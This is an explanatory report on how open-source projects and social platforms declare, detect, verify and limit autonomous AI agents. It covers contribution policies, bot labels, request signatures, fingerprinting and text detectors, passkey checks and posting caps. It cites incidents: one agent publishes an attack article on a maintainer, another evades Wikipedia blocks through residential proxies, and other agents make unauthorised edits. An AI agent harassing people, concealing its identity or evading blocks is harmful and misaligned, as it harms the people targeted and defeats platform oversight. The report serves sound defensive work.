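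Only 26 policies, about 9% of the total, explicitly forbid autonomous agents. The study's own figure of 13.8% is a share of the 188 countermeasures it recorded, not of the projects. The study does not report how many of the 26 also allow AI help, so at most 26 policies do both. For example, Rust-analyzer, a tool for programming in the language Rust, allows AI help but does not let autonomous agents open pull requests or issues. The widely used Python library Requests likewise accepts code written with a model's help but bans "unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw".

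The figure of 26 understates how many projects exclude such agents in practice. A project that expects a person to understand each change also rules out an agent whose operator reads nothing, and 189 policies make demands of this kind. Only three allow full automation. However, the search found AI policies in just 245 (12%) of the 2,000 popular repositories it covered.

Nearly all the policies cover code, but 57.7% give no guidance on AI in comments and discussion, the kind of output that harmed Shambaugh. The policies that do give guidance are stricter about communication than about code. Of all the policies, 27.8% forbid AI-written communication and about half as many permit it. DuckDB, a database project, warns that its maintainers may hide comments they believe a model wrote. A similar rule would have given matplotlib's maintainers a ready reason to hide the agent's comment.

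Some projects write instructions for agents, assuming that an agent will load them before it starts work. The instructions for Llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tell any agent working without human oversight to stop and to record in its memory that it should not contribute there. Those for DSPy, a Stanford library for building on language models, tell agents to have their user submit the contribution instead. This approach requires one paragraph of text and may turn away an agent whose operator was merely careless. It fails if the agent never loads the file or the operator has given it contrary instructions.

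Maintainers of the testing tool Vitest add the label "maybe automated" to any pull request or issue that appears to come entirely from an agent. It closes after three days unless a real person responds. A legitimate contributor only has to reply, and the maintainers do not have to prove that an agent wrote the submission.

Disclosure rules are harder to follow because projects disagree about the form disclosure should take. Some call for a note in the pull request, others for a line in the record of each change. RustPython requires a line beginning "Assisted-by" and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents often add by default. The Requests project tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags. An honest contributor can easily break one project's rule by following another's, and a platform cannot rely on searching for a standard marker.

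Hora and colleagues studied what the policies contain, not whether contributors obey them. They did not determine whether the countermeasures reduce low-quality work or mainly discourage newcomers. Maintainers are still experimenting. Of the 92 dedicated policy files the researchers tracked, 84 dated from 2026 and about half had already changed.

### Labels and named operators on X and Reddit

Social networks have more experience with labels, since harmless bots have posted weather reports and earthquake alerts there for years. X publishes some of the most detailed rules. As of May 2026, an automated account that used X's API had to display an "Automated" label on its profile, say in its bio that it was a bot and who ran it, and link to an account managed by a human. It also had to stop contacting anyone who asked it to stop.

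X prohibits hiding a bot's identity or passing a bot off as human. It also forbids automation outside its official API, such as a program that controls a web browser, and punishes this with permanent suspension. In February 2026, X publicly warned people running agents that it might suspend their accounts.

Developers must get X's approval through a support form before launching a bot that posts AI-written replies, and the ordinary limits on unsolicited replies also apply. It is unclear whether an agent's original posts need approval too. The heading above the rule is "AI-Generated Content & Replies", which could include them, but the summary at the end of the page mentions only replies. If original posts are exempt, an agent could publish an attack on someone without prior approval, provided it did not tag or reply to the target. X's general rules on abuse would still apply.

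X approves bots rather than individual messages, so approval cannot guarantee that a particular reply will be harmless. But it does create a record of who applied and what they said the bot would do. X also reserves the right to audit a developer's compliance once a year.

X's requirement to name an operator is loose. X gives "Bot by @yourcompany" as an example of an acceptable bio, and its rules do not ask for a legal name or for proof that the linked account's owner is who they claim to be. An anonymous operator could comply by linking one pseudonymous account to another. This would still give moderators a second account to suspend and somewhere to send a complaint, which is more than Shambaugh had.

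Reddit introduced a similar system in March 2026. Developers register their automated accounts, which then carry an [App] label. When an account looks suspicious, Reddit separately checks whether a human is behind it. Registration gives Reddit a contact for each registered account, and the label lets users see that the account is automated.

A label would have done little for Shambaugh, however. He already knew he was dealing with an agent, and a label on the account would not have hidden the article's claims from anyone else. Labels are more useful where readers might otherwise mistake a bot for a person, or several bots for a group of people.

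### How a signature makes an identity checkable

A dishonest operator could use a label to claim to be a well-known company. Websites have always had this problem with the programs that visit them, because those programs traditionally identify themselves with a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that any other program can copy. Cryptographic signatures let platforms check such claims.

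Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing automated requests. Engineers from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and from other firms have been developing it at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. It builds on that body's 2024 standard, HTTP Message Signatures, and works as follows:

1. The agent's operator, or the company that runs the agent for customers, creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own web domain.
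2. Before each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign selected parts of it. These include the name of the site it is contacting, the times at which the signature begins and expires, and an identifier for the key.
3. The software sends the signature with the request and indicates which domain holds the public key.
4. The platform fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired. It can also reject a one-time number that it has seen before, which prevents anyone from copying a signed request and sending it again.
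5. The platform decides under its own rules what to let the holder of that key do.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request, for that site and within that period. If the public key is on a known company's domain, the platform can be fairly confident that the request came from the company's systems, unless someone has stolen the key. The platform can then complain to the company or block everything signed with that key. OpenAI has signed requests from its ChatGPT agent in this way since 2025.

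The signature does not identify a person. Anyone can register a domain cheaply, so an unfamiliar domain may belong to an operator as anonymous as MJ Rathbun's. A company that runs agents for thousands of customers may sign all the agents' requests with one key, so that only the company's records can show which customer was responsible. The signature also does not show which model wrote the post, what instructions it received or whether a human approved the post.

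The signature may not cover the text of a post. The basic scheme signs the request's destination but not its body. To tie the signature to a particular post, the software also has to sign a digest, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. Even then, the platform learns only that the key's holder sent that text, not whether the text is true or harmless.

GitHub would have learned little from a signature on MJ Rathbun's requests. The agent's access token already showed which account was sending them, but not who was behind the account. Signatures are more useful to sites that programs visit without logging in. They would also help platforms recognise the same agent, if it used one key everywhere and the platforms compared records.

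Researchers have proposed identifiers that carry more information. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information others might need, including whom to contact if the instance malfunctions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, describes a credential through which a user authorises a particular agent to take specific actions. The design extends the protocols that already let people log in to one site with an account from another.

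A delegation credential would provide some of the information that a signature lacks, because it links the agent to a user and sets out the limits of its authority. If the agent had carried one from Jacobs, Wikipedia's editors would have known who authorised it. They would still have had to ask whether he chose the articles or read them, because a credential doesn't record whether a user supervises the agent after authorising it. The credential would also be only as reliable as the company that checked the user's identity.

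### Operators who do not declare their agents

All these rules depend on operators being willing to declare their agents, and a ban gives them a reason not to. TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an agent and lost the right to edit within days. According to ForkLog, Lebleu told 404 Media that editors were lucky this agent operated openly, because others have an incentive to hide what they are to avoid a ban.

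Soon after the first case, on 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent. The account, HermeneuticMind, was making model-written edits across a range of articles. According to The Wikipedian, it ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Editors blocked it too, but only after they had recognised its output.

Large companies' agents can also break the rules. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported activity that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI’s ‘Rogue’ Agents Across Its Platforms* (Gil, 2026) describes unauthorised edits, a failed attempt to exploit a public note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its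 systems or data. It had to trace the activity itself, and it cited the difficulty of such investigations as a concern.

Platforms can encourage disclosure by penalising concealment more heavily than automation. Deno, a project for running JavaScript programs, states that there is "no penalty for using AI tools" but rejects pull requests if its maintainers suspect undisclosed use. A platform could similarly give declared agents more access than unidentified programs get, and remove undeclared agents when it finds them. This would give operators who want to contribute a reason to register, but not those who want to harass somebody. Moderators who discovered a harasser's undeclared agent could still remove it for failing to declare, without first deciding whether its claims about the victim were false.

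## Finding agents that do not declare themselves

A rule that agents must declare themselves depends on the platform finding some of the ones that don't. An undeclared agent usually posts from an ordinary account, so staff have to infer from the account's behaviour whether a program is running it. They can look for traces of the agent's software and examine when the account posts, its pattern of activity across the site, and its writing style. They can also ask for evidence that a person is using the account. All of these methods detect programs or text written by programs, and most of what they find will be harmless.

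### Marks that coding tools leave

Many coding tools add text that identifies them to their work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a line to each commit (a recorded change to the code) that names Claude as a co-author. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex add links to their websites. A program can search for these lines and links. It can also check account names, because some companies run their agents from accounts that only they control.

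*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used account names and signatures in the text to find 2,830,284 pull requests by agents. Account names alone were unreliable because some agents work from their user's own account, so the study required a signature for those agents. A signature can also mislead if one agent quotes another's, but this seems to be rare, since only 98 of about 4.1 million review entries matched more than one agent.

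False alarms are a small problem when searching for agents by their signatures, but the search can't show how many agents it misses. An operator can turn off a signature with one line of configuration, and some projects, such as Requests, tell contributors to remove it.

### Fingerprints in pull requests

An agent may be recognisable without its signature. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests from five agents: Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The study measured 41 features of each pull request, such as the length of its commit messages, the number of files it changed and how many comments the code contained. It then trained a classifier that combines many small decision trees to identify the agent from these features.

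The classifier reached an F1 score of 97.2% at identifying which of five agents had written a pull request. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pull requests attributed to an agent that that agent had written) and recall (the share of an agent's pull requests that the classifier attributed to it). Despite the high average, recall for Claude Code was only 57%. The test included no human work, so the score does not measure how often the classifier would mistake a person for an agent.

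Ghaleb's *AgenTag* (2026) addressed this by adding 6,618 pull requests labelled as human. The system first deletes signatures, links and tool names so that it cannot use them to identify the source. It then converts the title, description and commit messages into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and learns to group pull requests from the same source.

On equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, the system scored an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. Part of the score could have come from recognising the projects, because the human examples came from more popular ones. Ghaleb ran a stricter test on 810 repositories that contained both kinds of work, training on some and testing on others. The score from the title and description fell to 0.81. The code alone scored 0.65, so an agent's description of a change is easier to recognise than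 its code.

The false positive rate, the share of human items that the system wrongly flags, is harder to establish because some pull requests labelled as human also involved AI. Ghaleb found explicit signs of an AI tool in 334 of them, or 5%. The system gave 10.5% of the human-labelled pull requests a probability above 0.5 of being an agent's, and 1.3% a probability above 0.9. These figures are upper limits on the false positive rate. Of the 87 pull requests above 0.9, about 39% carried an explicit AI mark that the system had not seen. Removing those leaves 53, or roughly 0.8% of the human-labelled pull requests without such a mark, and agents may have written some of those too. A strict threshold can therefore keep false alarms low, but it will also miss more agents, and the F1 score does not show how many.

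New agents are harder to detect. Ghaleb trained the system on four agents and tested it on the fifth. When a pull request from the unfamiliar agent was randomly paired with another, the system rated the unfamiliar agent's as more unusual about 84% of the time. Ghaleb considers this good enough for "triage rather than adjudication". An agent like MJ Rathbun would also be unfamiliar to the system, since OpenClaw is not among the five. The data also ended in July 2025. When Ghaleb trained the system on older pull requests and tested it on newer ones, its score for Devin dropped from 0.88 to 0.71 within about seven months. An operator can also try to avoid detection by telling an agent to write more like a person.

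Published lists of agents' habits can mislead maintainers who want to spot agents by eye. The first study described Codex as writing long, multi-line commit messages, while the second found that Codex is unusually brief. The earlier measure showed that message format helped to identify Codex, but not whether long or short messages pointed to it. Signatures also distorted the measurements by adding lines to messages that would otherwise have had only one.

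### Posting times

OpenClaw wakes its agents on a schedule, which can show in the timing of their posts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this timing to separate agents running on their own from agents that people were prompting. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. An account that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of 0. If its intervals are one hour, one hour, one hour and thirteen hours, the mean is still four hours but the coefficient is 1.3.

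Li treated accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans. The data covered Moltbook's first two weeks, with 226,938 posts and 55,932 accounts. The calculation required at least five posts per account, and only 9,838 accounts had that many. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as influenced by humans, and the rest were in between.

Li labelled 54% of the classifiable Moltbook accounts "influenced by humans", a category that includes real agents whose operators told them to post something. Another 82% of all accounts had posted too little to be included. This study is the source of the estimate Shambaugh cited, but it doesn't show that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

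Li did not know the true status of any account, so the study has no error rates. Its main test of the method uses a security breach that took Moltbook offline and reset every agent's access token. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents directed by people came back first. But Li also explains a high autonomous rate over the days after the restart by saying that scheduled agents resumed before their operators did. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. These inconsistencies make the test too unreliable to validate the method.

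A platform can't assume that an account with irregular timing is run by a person. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 of the most active Moltbook agents that were still running after 40 days, and by its measure 99 had irregular timing. Over a quarter of the intervals between their actions were shorter than a second, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The agents worked in rapid bursts with long pauses between them, which makes the coefficient high. The study counted comments, which Li had left out, so it is not an exact test of Li's thresholds.

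Activity too fast for a person is better evidence that a program runs the account. Activity that continues without a break for sleep, like MJ Rathbun's 59 hours on GitHub, is too, although several people sharing an account, or one person using a scheduling tool, could produce a similar record. This sign also takes many hours to appear, and MJ Rathbun published its article only eight hours into that period, when it had been active for no longer than a person's working day.

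### Patterns across an account's activity

A platform can also measure how much an account posts and in how many places. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, compared five Moltbook communities, on subjects such as philosophy and trading, with Reddit communities of the same names. They collected 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit over the same two weeks.

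The average Moltbook agent wrote 14.8 posts and comments, compared with 2.3 for the average Reddit user. The most prolific agent wrote 4,219, almost 20 times the Reddit maximum of 216. Agents were also more likely to move between subjects, with about a third (33.8%) active in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users.

The last comparison gives an idea of how a detector might perform, though the study did not test one. A rule that flagged anyone active in two or more of these communities would have caught 33.8% of the agents and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the people, assuming all the Reddit users were people. This estimate is probably too favourable. The five communities were a large part of early Moltbook and a tiny part of Reddit, so an agent was more likely to turn up in two of them for that reason alone. An agent on Reddit may also behave differently from one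 on a site built for agents. Also, 42% of the Moltbook agents posted only once, which leaves no pattern to find.

Comparing accounts can reveal more than studying each one alone. Li found four Moltbook accounts that had written 32% of the comments collected in the study's first phase. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one script was posting from each account in turn. This method works well for finding groups, but a lone agent such as MJ Rathbun has no partner accounts to compare it with.

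### The style of the text

AI-text detectors need only a single post. Developers train a classifier on texts written by people and by language models. The classifier then scores each new text and reports it as AI-written if the score is above a threshold the developers choose. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more people.

A detector has to recognise text from models newer than those it was trained on. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) tested this by leaving all text by Anthropic's Claude out of the training data. On 11,658 samples of Claude and human writing, the detector caught every Claude text. It also wrongly flagged 3.07% of the human texts, and these tended to be formal.

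Detectors are much less reliable on short texts. *MELD* (2026) describes a detector that caught 97.5% of AI text at a false positive rate of 1% on a set of about 50,000 examples. However, the threshold its developers saved for everyday use, which was also meant to give a 1% false positive rate, gave 1.6% on the same set and 5.5% on texts of 192 words or fewer. Most comments on a social network or in a pull request are shorter than that. The agent's 1,100-word article about Shambaugh would have been much easier to detect than the brief comment that linked to it.

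Commercial detectors have done better in a small test. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tried Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models, including Reddit posts, and neither made a mistake. But 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 1.5%, which would wrongly flag many people on a large platform.

AI text is harder to detect after it has been edited. When experts had revised the AI text, *MELD* rated it as more likely to be AI-written than the human text in about 82% of random pairs, down from over 99% in its main test. Three other public detectors scored between 51% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%.

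A perfect detector of AI-generated text would show whether AI wrote a post, but not whether an agent published it. It would flag both an agent's post and one that a person asked a chatbot to write, then read carefully and posted by hand. Timing and activity patterns are better evidence of who is operating the account.

### Asking for proof that a person is present

Since none of these signals is conclusive, a platform may ask a suspicious account to prove that a person is behind it. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced such a check on 25 March 2026, under the title "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". The check is separate from the labels for declared bots. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, Reddit looks at signals such as how quickly an account tries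 to write or post. Most users will never see the check, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail it.

Reddit's preferred method is a passkey. Like Web Bot Auth, it uses a private and a public key, but the private key stays on the user's phone, computer or security key. Reddit sends a random challenge, which the device signs only after the user provides a fingerprint, face scan, PIN or touch.

The fingerprint or face scan stays on the device, so Reddit learns nothing about who the person is. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* quotes Huffman as saying in an interview that a method like Face ID "proves there's a person there or gets you pretty far". Reddit was more modest in its announcement, saying that a passkey offers no proof beyond "a human probably did something", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human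 accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

Some software can store passkeys too, so a platform may want to know what kind of device answered. Ronacher (2025), in *Passkeys and Modern Authentication*, explains that a website can use a feature called attestation to find this out, for example to distinguish a physical security key from a password manager. Accepting only certain devices would make automated answers harder, but it would also exclude people without those devices.

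Outside companies can provide stronger evidence. World ID, which Reddit named as an example, uses biometrics to confirm that the holder is a distinct person, without giving Reddit a name. One person can create any number of passkeys, so someone running a hundred accounts could pass a passkey check on each. A credential limited to one per person would prevent this if the platform accepted it for only one account. That limit could exclude many accounts. Li cites the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Reddit considers government ID checks the least private option and uses them where countries such as the United Kingdom and Australia require them.

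A person can pass any of these checks and then hand the account to an agent, which carries on posting with an access token. Passing proves that somebody with a suitable device, or a particular individual in the case of World ID, cooperated at that moment. It doesn't prove that this person wrote the earlier posts or will read the later ones. MJ Rathbun's operator was available to answer the agent's messages and could have passed a passkey check in seconds.

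The check is more effective against operators who are inattentive or run too many accounts to monitor each one. Reddit could catch some of the others by repeating the check when an account's behaviour changes. A more basic weakness is that Reddit checks only accounts it already suspects. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) criticises this policy and describes how an advertiser could buy an old account to plant a recommendation. Such an account may not arouse suspicion because it has years of ordinary activity.

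### Why an accurate detector can be wrong half the time

Checking only suspicious accounts does have a statistical advantage. The proportion of flagged accounts that really are agents depends on how common agents are among the accounts a platform tests, as well as on the quality of the detector:

Precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the share of accounts that are undeclared agents, TPR (the true positive rate, or recall) is the share of those agents that the detector catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of people it flags by mistake. The top of the fraction counts the flagged agents, and the bottom adds the wrongly flagged people.

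Suppose a platform tests 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are undeclared agents, with a detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. There are 10,000 agents, and the detector flags 9,000 of them. There are also 990,000 people, and it flags 9,900 of those. Of the 18,900 flagged accounts, only 48% are agents. The same detector does far better where agents are common:

| Share of accounts that are undeclared agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Precision |
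|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 40% | 360,000 | 6,000 | 98% |

Published precision scores can mislead because precision depends on the share of texts that AI wrote. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* reports a precision of 97% in its test on Claude's writing, but half of the texts in that test were Claude's. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 25%. Short posts lower precision further. *MELD* showed a 5.5% false positive rate on short texts. At that rate, if 1% of a million accounts were agents, a detector that caught 90% of them would also wrongly flag over 54,000 people, for a precision of 14%.

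Testing every post increases the chance that a person will be wrongly flagged as an agent. If each post by a person has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, someone who writes 50 posts has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, the errors probably cluster, so a detector flags some people repeatedly and most people not at all.

No platform knows p exactly, and it varies from place to place. The 40% in the table is close to the share of GitHub pull requests that began as an agent's draft in September, but that share includes declared and supervised agents. Staff can improve their estimate by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts, though they cannot always determine who runs each one.

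A platform can raise precision by combining signals. Suppose it runs a second test, with the same error rates, on the 18,900 accounts flagged in the 1% example. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, 8,100 agents and 99 people remain flagged, and precision rises to almost 99%. Two text detectors would probably achieve much lower precision, because they are likely to misclassify the same formal prose. A text detector and a timing test have less in common. Li found practically no association between posting rhythm and simple features of the text on Moltbook. This is encouraging, but two signals would also be unrelated if one of them measured nothing useful.

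Given these numbers, a flag is a much better reason for a further check than for a ban. If the platform in the 1% example asked all 18,900 flagged accounts to use a passkey, most of the 9,900 people flagged by mistake would lose only a few seconds. Banning the accounts would remove all 9,900 people. Even at 40%, where 98% of flags are correct, banning every flagged account would remove 6,000 people. Maintainers can also use a check instead of a ban on a smaller scale, as Vitest does when it labels a contribution "maybe automated" and waits for a person to answer.

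### People who look like agents

Detectors make more mistakes on some kinds of writing than on others. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* tended to flag formal writing, and *MELD* was less reliable on short texts. On GitHub, careful contributors may also be mistaken for agents. Ghaleb read the 40 pull requests labelled as human that looked most like an agent's work, and found that 30 had a structured template and conventionally formatted commit messages. Fourteen of those disclosed AI help. The rest may have come from agents, or from people who had followed a project's instructions unusually well.

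People whom a platform wrongly flags may lose access to their work and contacts, and they have no easy way to prove that they wrote a post themselves. Some of this happened to the security specialists whose accounts GitHub hid without warning, though for reasons unrelated to AI. A newcomer to a software project who is accused of being a bot may lose interest in contributing. Even rare mistakes can affect many people. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day. If just 1% of those removals were wrong, 1,000 people would lose an account every day.

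Some people have no suitable device for the passkey check, and others will miss the request or distrust it. A platform that treats a missing response as proof of automation will restrict some of these people. It could reduce the harm by allowing plenty of time, offering more than one way to respond, and having a person hear appeals. Identity documents are a poor fallback on a site where people discuss their health or criticise their employer under a pseudonym.

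A text detector may correctly flag a post as AI-written even though a person, not an agent, posted it. That person might have used a model to translate the post or tidy up the grammar, and still have read every word and meant it. Reddit's rules allow people to write posts with AI, though individual communities may forbid it. Wikipedia permits the use of AI for basic copyediting. At least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests in Ghaleb's data came from people who had used an AI tool and left its mark in place.

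A text detector may flag a person who posts a chatbot's words. Whether that flag is a mistake depends on the platform's rule. If the site bans generated text, the detector is at least testing for what the rule prohibits. But a site that only requires agents to declare themselves has no rule against what this person did, so staff need evidence about who is running the account before they act against it.

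## Limiting how much an agent can post and whom it can reach

A platform can limit an account without knowing whether a program runs it. The platform can cap how many contributions an unfamiliar account may have open, slow its requests, or stop it from replying to people who have not contacted it first. Software can enforce these limits by counting or checking a list, so nobody has to judge a post's content. But the limits also restrict harmless newcomers.

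### GitHub's limits on contributions

GitHub gave maintainers a series of optional settings during 2026, including two in February. One turns pull requests off and hides the existing ones, which suits a project that only publishes a copy of code kept elsewhere. The other lets only collaborators, who have permission to change the project's files, open pull requests. Everyone else can still read and comment on them. Danjou describes how Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing program tldraw, had already stopped taking outside pull requests. Ruiz asked why he would want someone else to write the code if that was now the easy part.

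In June, GitHub added a milder option, a cap on how many pull requests a user without write access can have open in a project at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by Copilot or another agent count toward the user's limit. Handing the work to an agent therefore doesn't raise that limit, although an agent with its own account would have a separate one.

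Drafts do not count toward the cap. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only*, a developer objected that they could still clutter a project's list and offer a way around it. Camilla Moraes of GitHub replied that maintainers can filter drafts out and that the company was open to changing the rule.

Maintainers can also use a bypass list to exempt up to 100 trusted users from the cap without giving them write access, according to GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository*. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* announced that an organisation could set the cap for all its projects.

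*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that since 28 October, projects have also been able to automatically exempt accounts above a certain age, or users with a certain number of pull requests already merged there. *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an article labelled "AI-generated", adds that meeting either condition is enough and that GitHub gave no default thresholds. Merged work is much better evidence of trustworthiness than account age, because a maintainer has to have accepted the work, while an agent's account gets older just as fast as a person's.

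GitHub has applied similar restrictions to issues, the threads in which users report faults and request features. At the end of June, it added an option to let only collaborators create issues (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). In August, it exempted trusted helpers who sort issues but cannot change the code (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). Chiang worries more about this restriction than about the cap on pull requests, because issues are the main way people who do not write code report problems.

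In its June article, GitHub also said it was developing a cap on open issues and exploring limits that would work across projects. The changes it released in August and October extended the existing settings instead.

None of the settings introduced in 2026 restricts comments on existing threads, but an older GitHub feature lets a project block comments, issues and pull requests from certain users for a limited period, from 24 hours to six months. The mildest version blocks accounts less than a day old. Stricter versions block everyone who has not contributed before, or everyone who is not a collaborator. Limiting activity to previous contributors would have blocked both MJ Rathbun's pull request and its comment linking to the article, but matplotlib's maintainers had no reason to expect an attack.

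### Why a cap on each project leaves a gap

If 100 projects each limit an account to three open pull requests, each project's maintainers have at most three from that account to review, but volunteers across GitHub could have 300 in total. An operator who used both the personal and the machine account that GitHub's terms allow could have 600 open.

GitHub acknowledged that a cap on each project "does nothing" about someone who opens pull requests across hundreds of projects, so it was exploring wider controls.

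The cap limits how many pull requests an account can have open at one time, not how many it can send in a day. If maintainers closed each request after six hours, an account with a cap of three could open 12 a day in the same project. Maintainers who reject poor work quickly therefore make room for more of it, unless they also block the account. A daily limit would prevent this, but it would also delay a useful contributor whose small fixes get merged quickly.

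### Lists that projects share

Some maintainers have tried sharing information about contributors between projects. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, adopted a policy of permanently banning people who submit bad AI-generated code. According to Danjou, their names also go on a public list that other projects can use. Hashimoto has also published Vouch, a system that requires someone to vouch for new contributors before they can contribute.

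A ban list doesn't block newcomers, but an operator can evade it by opening a new account. A vouching list is harder to evade because nobody has vouched for the new account, but it can also keep out genuine newcomers, such as a student making a first contribution. When projects share their lists, a maintainer who wrongly bans someone from one project may also shut them out of many others, where nobody has seen the original dispute.

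Trusted accounts can do harm too. Chiang argues that limits on outsiders solve the problem of volume but not the problem of trust. The malicious releases in two major attacks, the xz back door and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from developer accounts that were already trusted. These attacks involved malicious code, not harassment, but a vouching list has the same weakness against either, because it records what someone thought of an account before it misbehaved.

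### Limits on requests and replies

Platforms can also apply limits to every account on the site. GitLab (2026) introduced new limits on 19 October for free accounts and for programs that do not sign in, and will extend them to paid plans in January 2027. A program that does not sign in can make 60 requests an hour from each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Signing in raises the limit. A program that exceeds its limit gets an error message and a time to wait before trying again.

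GitLab designed these limits to keep the service fast as automated traffic grows, and it expected almost all users to stay within them. The limits can slow an agent that floods the site with requests, but MJ Rathbun's attack took so few that it would have stayed within even GitLab's hourly limit for anonymous programs.

Since 23 February 2026, X has allowed a program using its API to reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. The rule applies to the free, basic, professional and pay-per-use plans. Cubbins, a technology reporter, describes it as a response to bots that posted AI-written replies to popular posts within seconds.

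This approach is better suited to stopping harassment than a volume limit is, because it can block the first unwanted reply. It also lets the recipient decide whether the agent may reply. But it mainly protects people who have had no dealings with the agent. Shambaugh, for example, had already answered MJ Rathbun when he closed its pull request. On X, mentioning an agent in a post, even to tell it to stop, allows it to reply to that post.

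The rule has two larger gaps. Programs can still publish original posts, including posts about a particular person. Enterprise customers are also exempt, and *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* reports that X encouraged developers who needed unprompted replies for moderation or customer service to consider the enterprise plan. The exemption keeps some useful bots running, but a well-funded operator can afford the plan and a small volunteer project may not be able to.

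### Which pull requests maintainers call slop

Maintainers want these limits mainly because of "AI slop", their term for low-quality generated work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined what maintainers do with it. The researchers searched the histories of 10,000 popular and actively maintained GitHub projects, up to the end of July 2026, for pull requests whose titles or labels included terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". They found 1,959 matches. One researcher checked these by hand and removed 173 false matches, some from projects where "slop" meant something else.

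The remaining 1,786 pull requests came from 76 projects. Transformers, a machine-learning library, had 454 and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291, together about 42% of the total. The earliest dated from July 2024. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May.

Maintainers merged only 11 (0.6%) of the 1,786. Another 1,748 (97.9%) closed without a merge, half of them within about six hours, and the other 27 were still open. The contributor disclosed the use of AI up front in 13.9% of cases, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

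The researchers also read the discussions and classified the reasons that maintainers gave for flagging or closing each pull request. One pull request could have several. The most common were:

| Maintainer's reason | All 76 projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated, with nothing more | 117 | 79 |
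| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Contributor's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |

The 439 with no stated reason are about a quarter of the total, and more than three-quarters of them came from the two largest projects. Raskin and colleagues suggest that tired maintainers may have stopped giving reasons, though some projects may have a policy of not answering such submissions. A program can check for some of the other reasons without guessing about the sender, such as whether the software still builds (a failure that maintainers cited 42 times) or whether the description includes proof of testing.

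The study cannot show how good AI-written contributions are in general, because it includes only items that somebody had already marked as slop. The share merged is tiny largely because maintainers rarely put that label on work they intend to accept. GitHub's 90% merge rate for agents' pull requests covers a very different group. The 13.9% disclosure rate is also a poor measure of how honest AI users are as a whole, because the sample leaves out contributors who disclosed AI use and sent good work.

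The sample also leaves out poor submissions that maintainers closed without using any of the search terms, so 76 affected projects is a minimum. It does not separate autonomous agents from people who pasted in a chatbot's output, and some of the contributors may have been inexperienced. The researchers take some reassurance from only 4.1% of contributors protesting, but a beginner may well leave without arguing after a maintainer calls their work slop.

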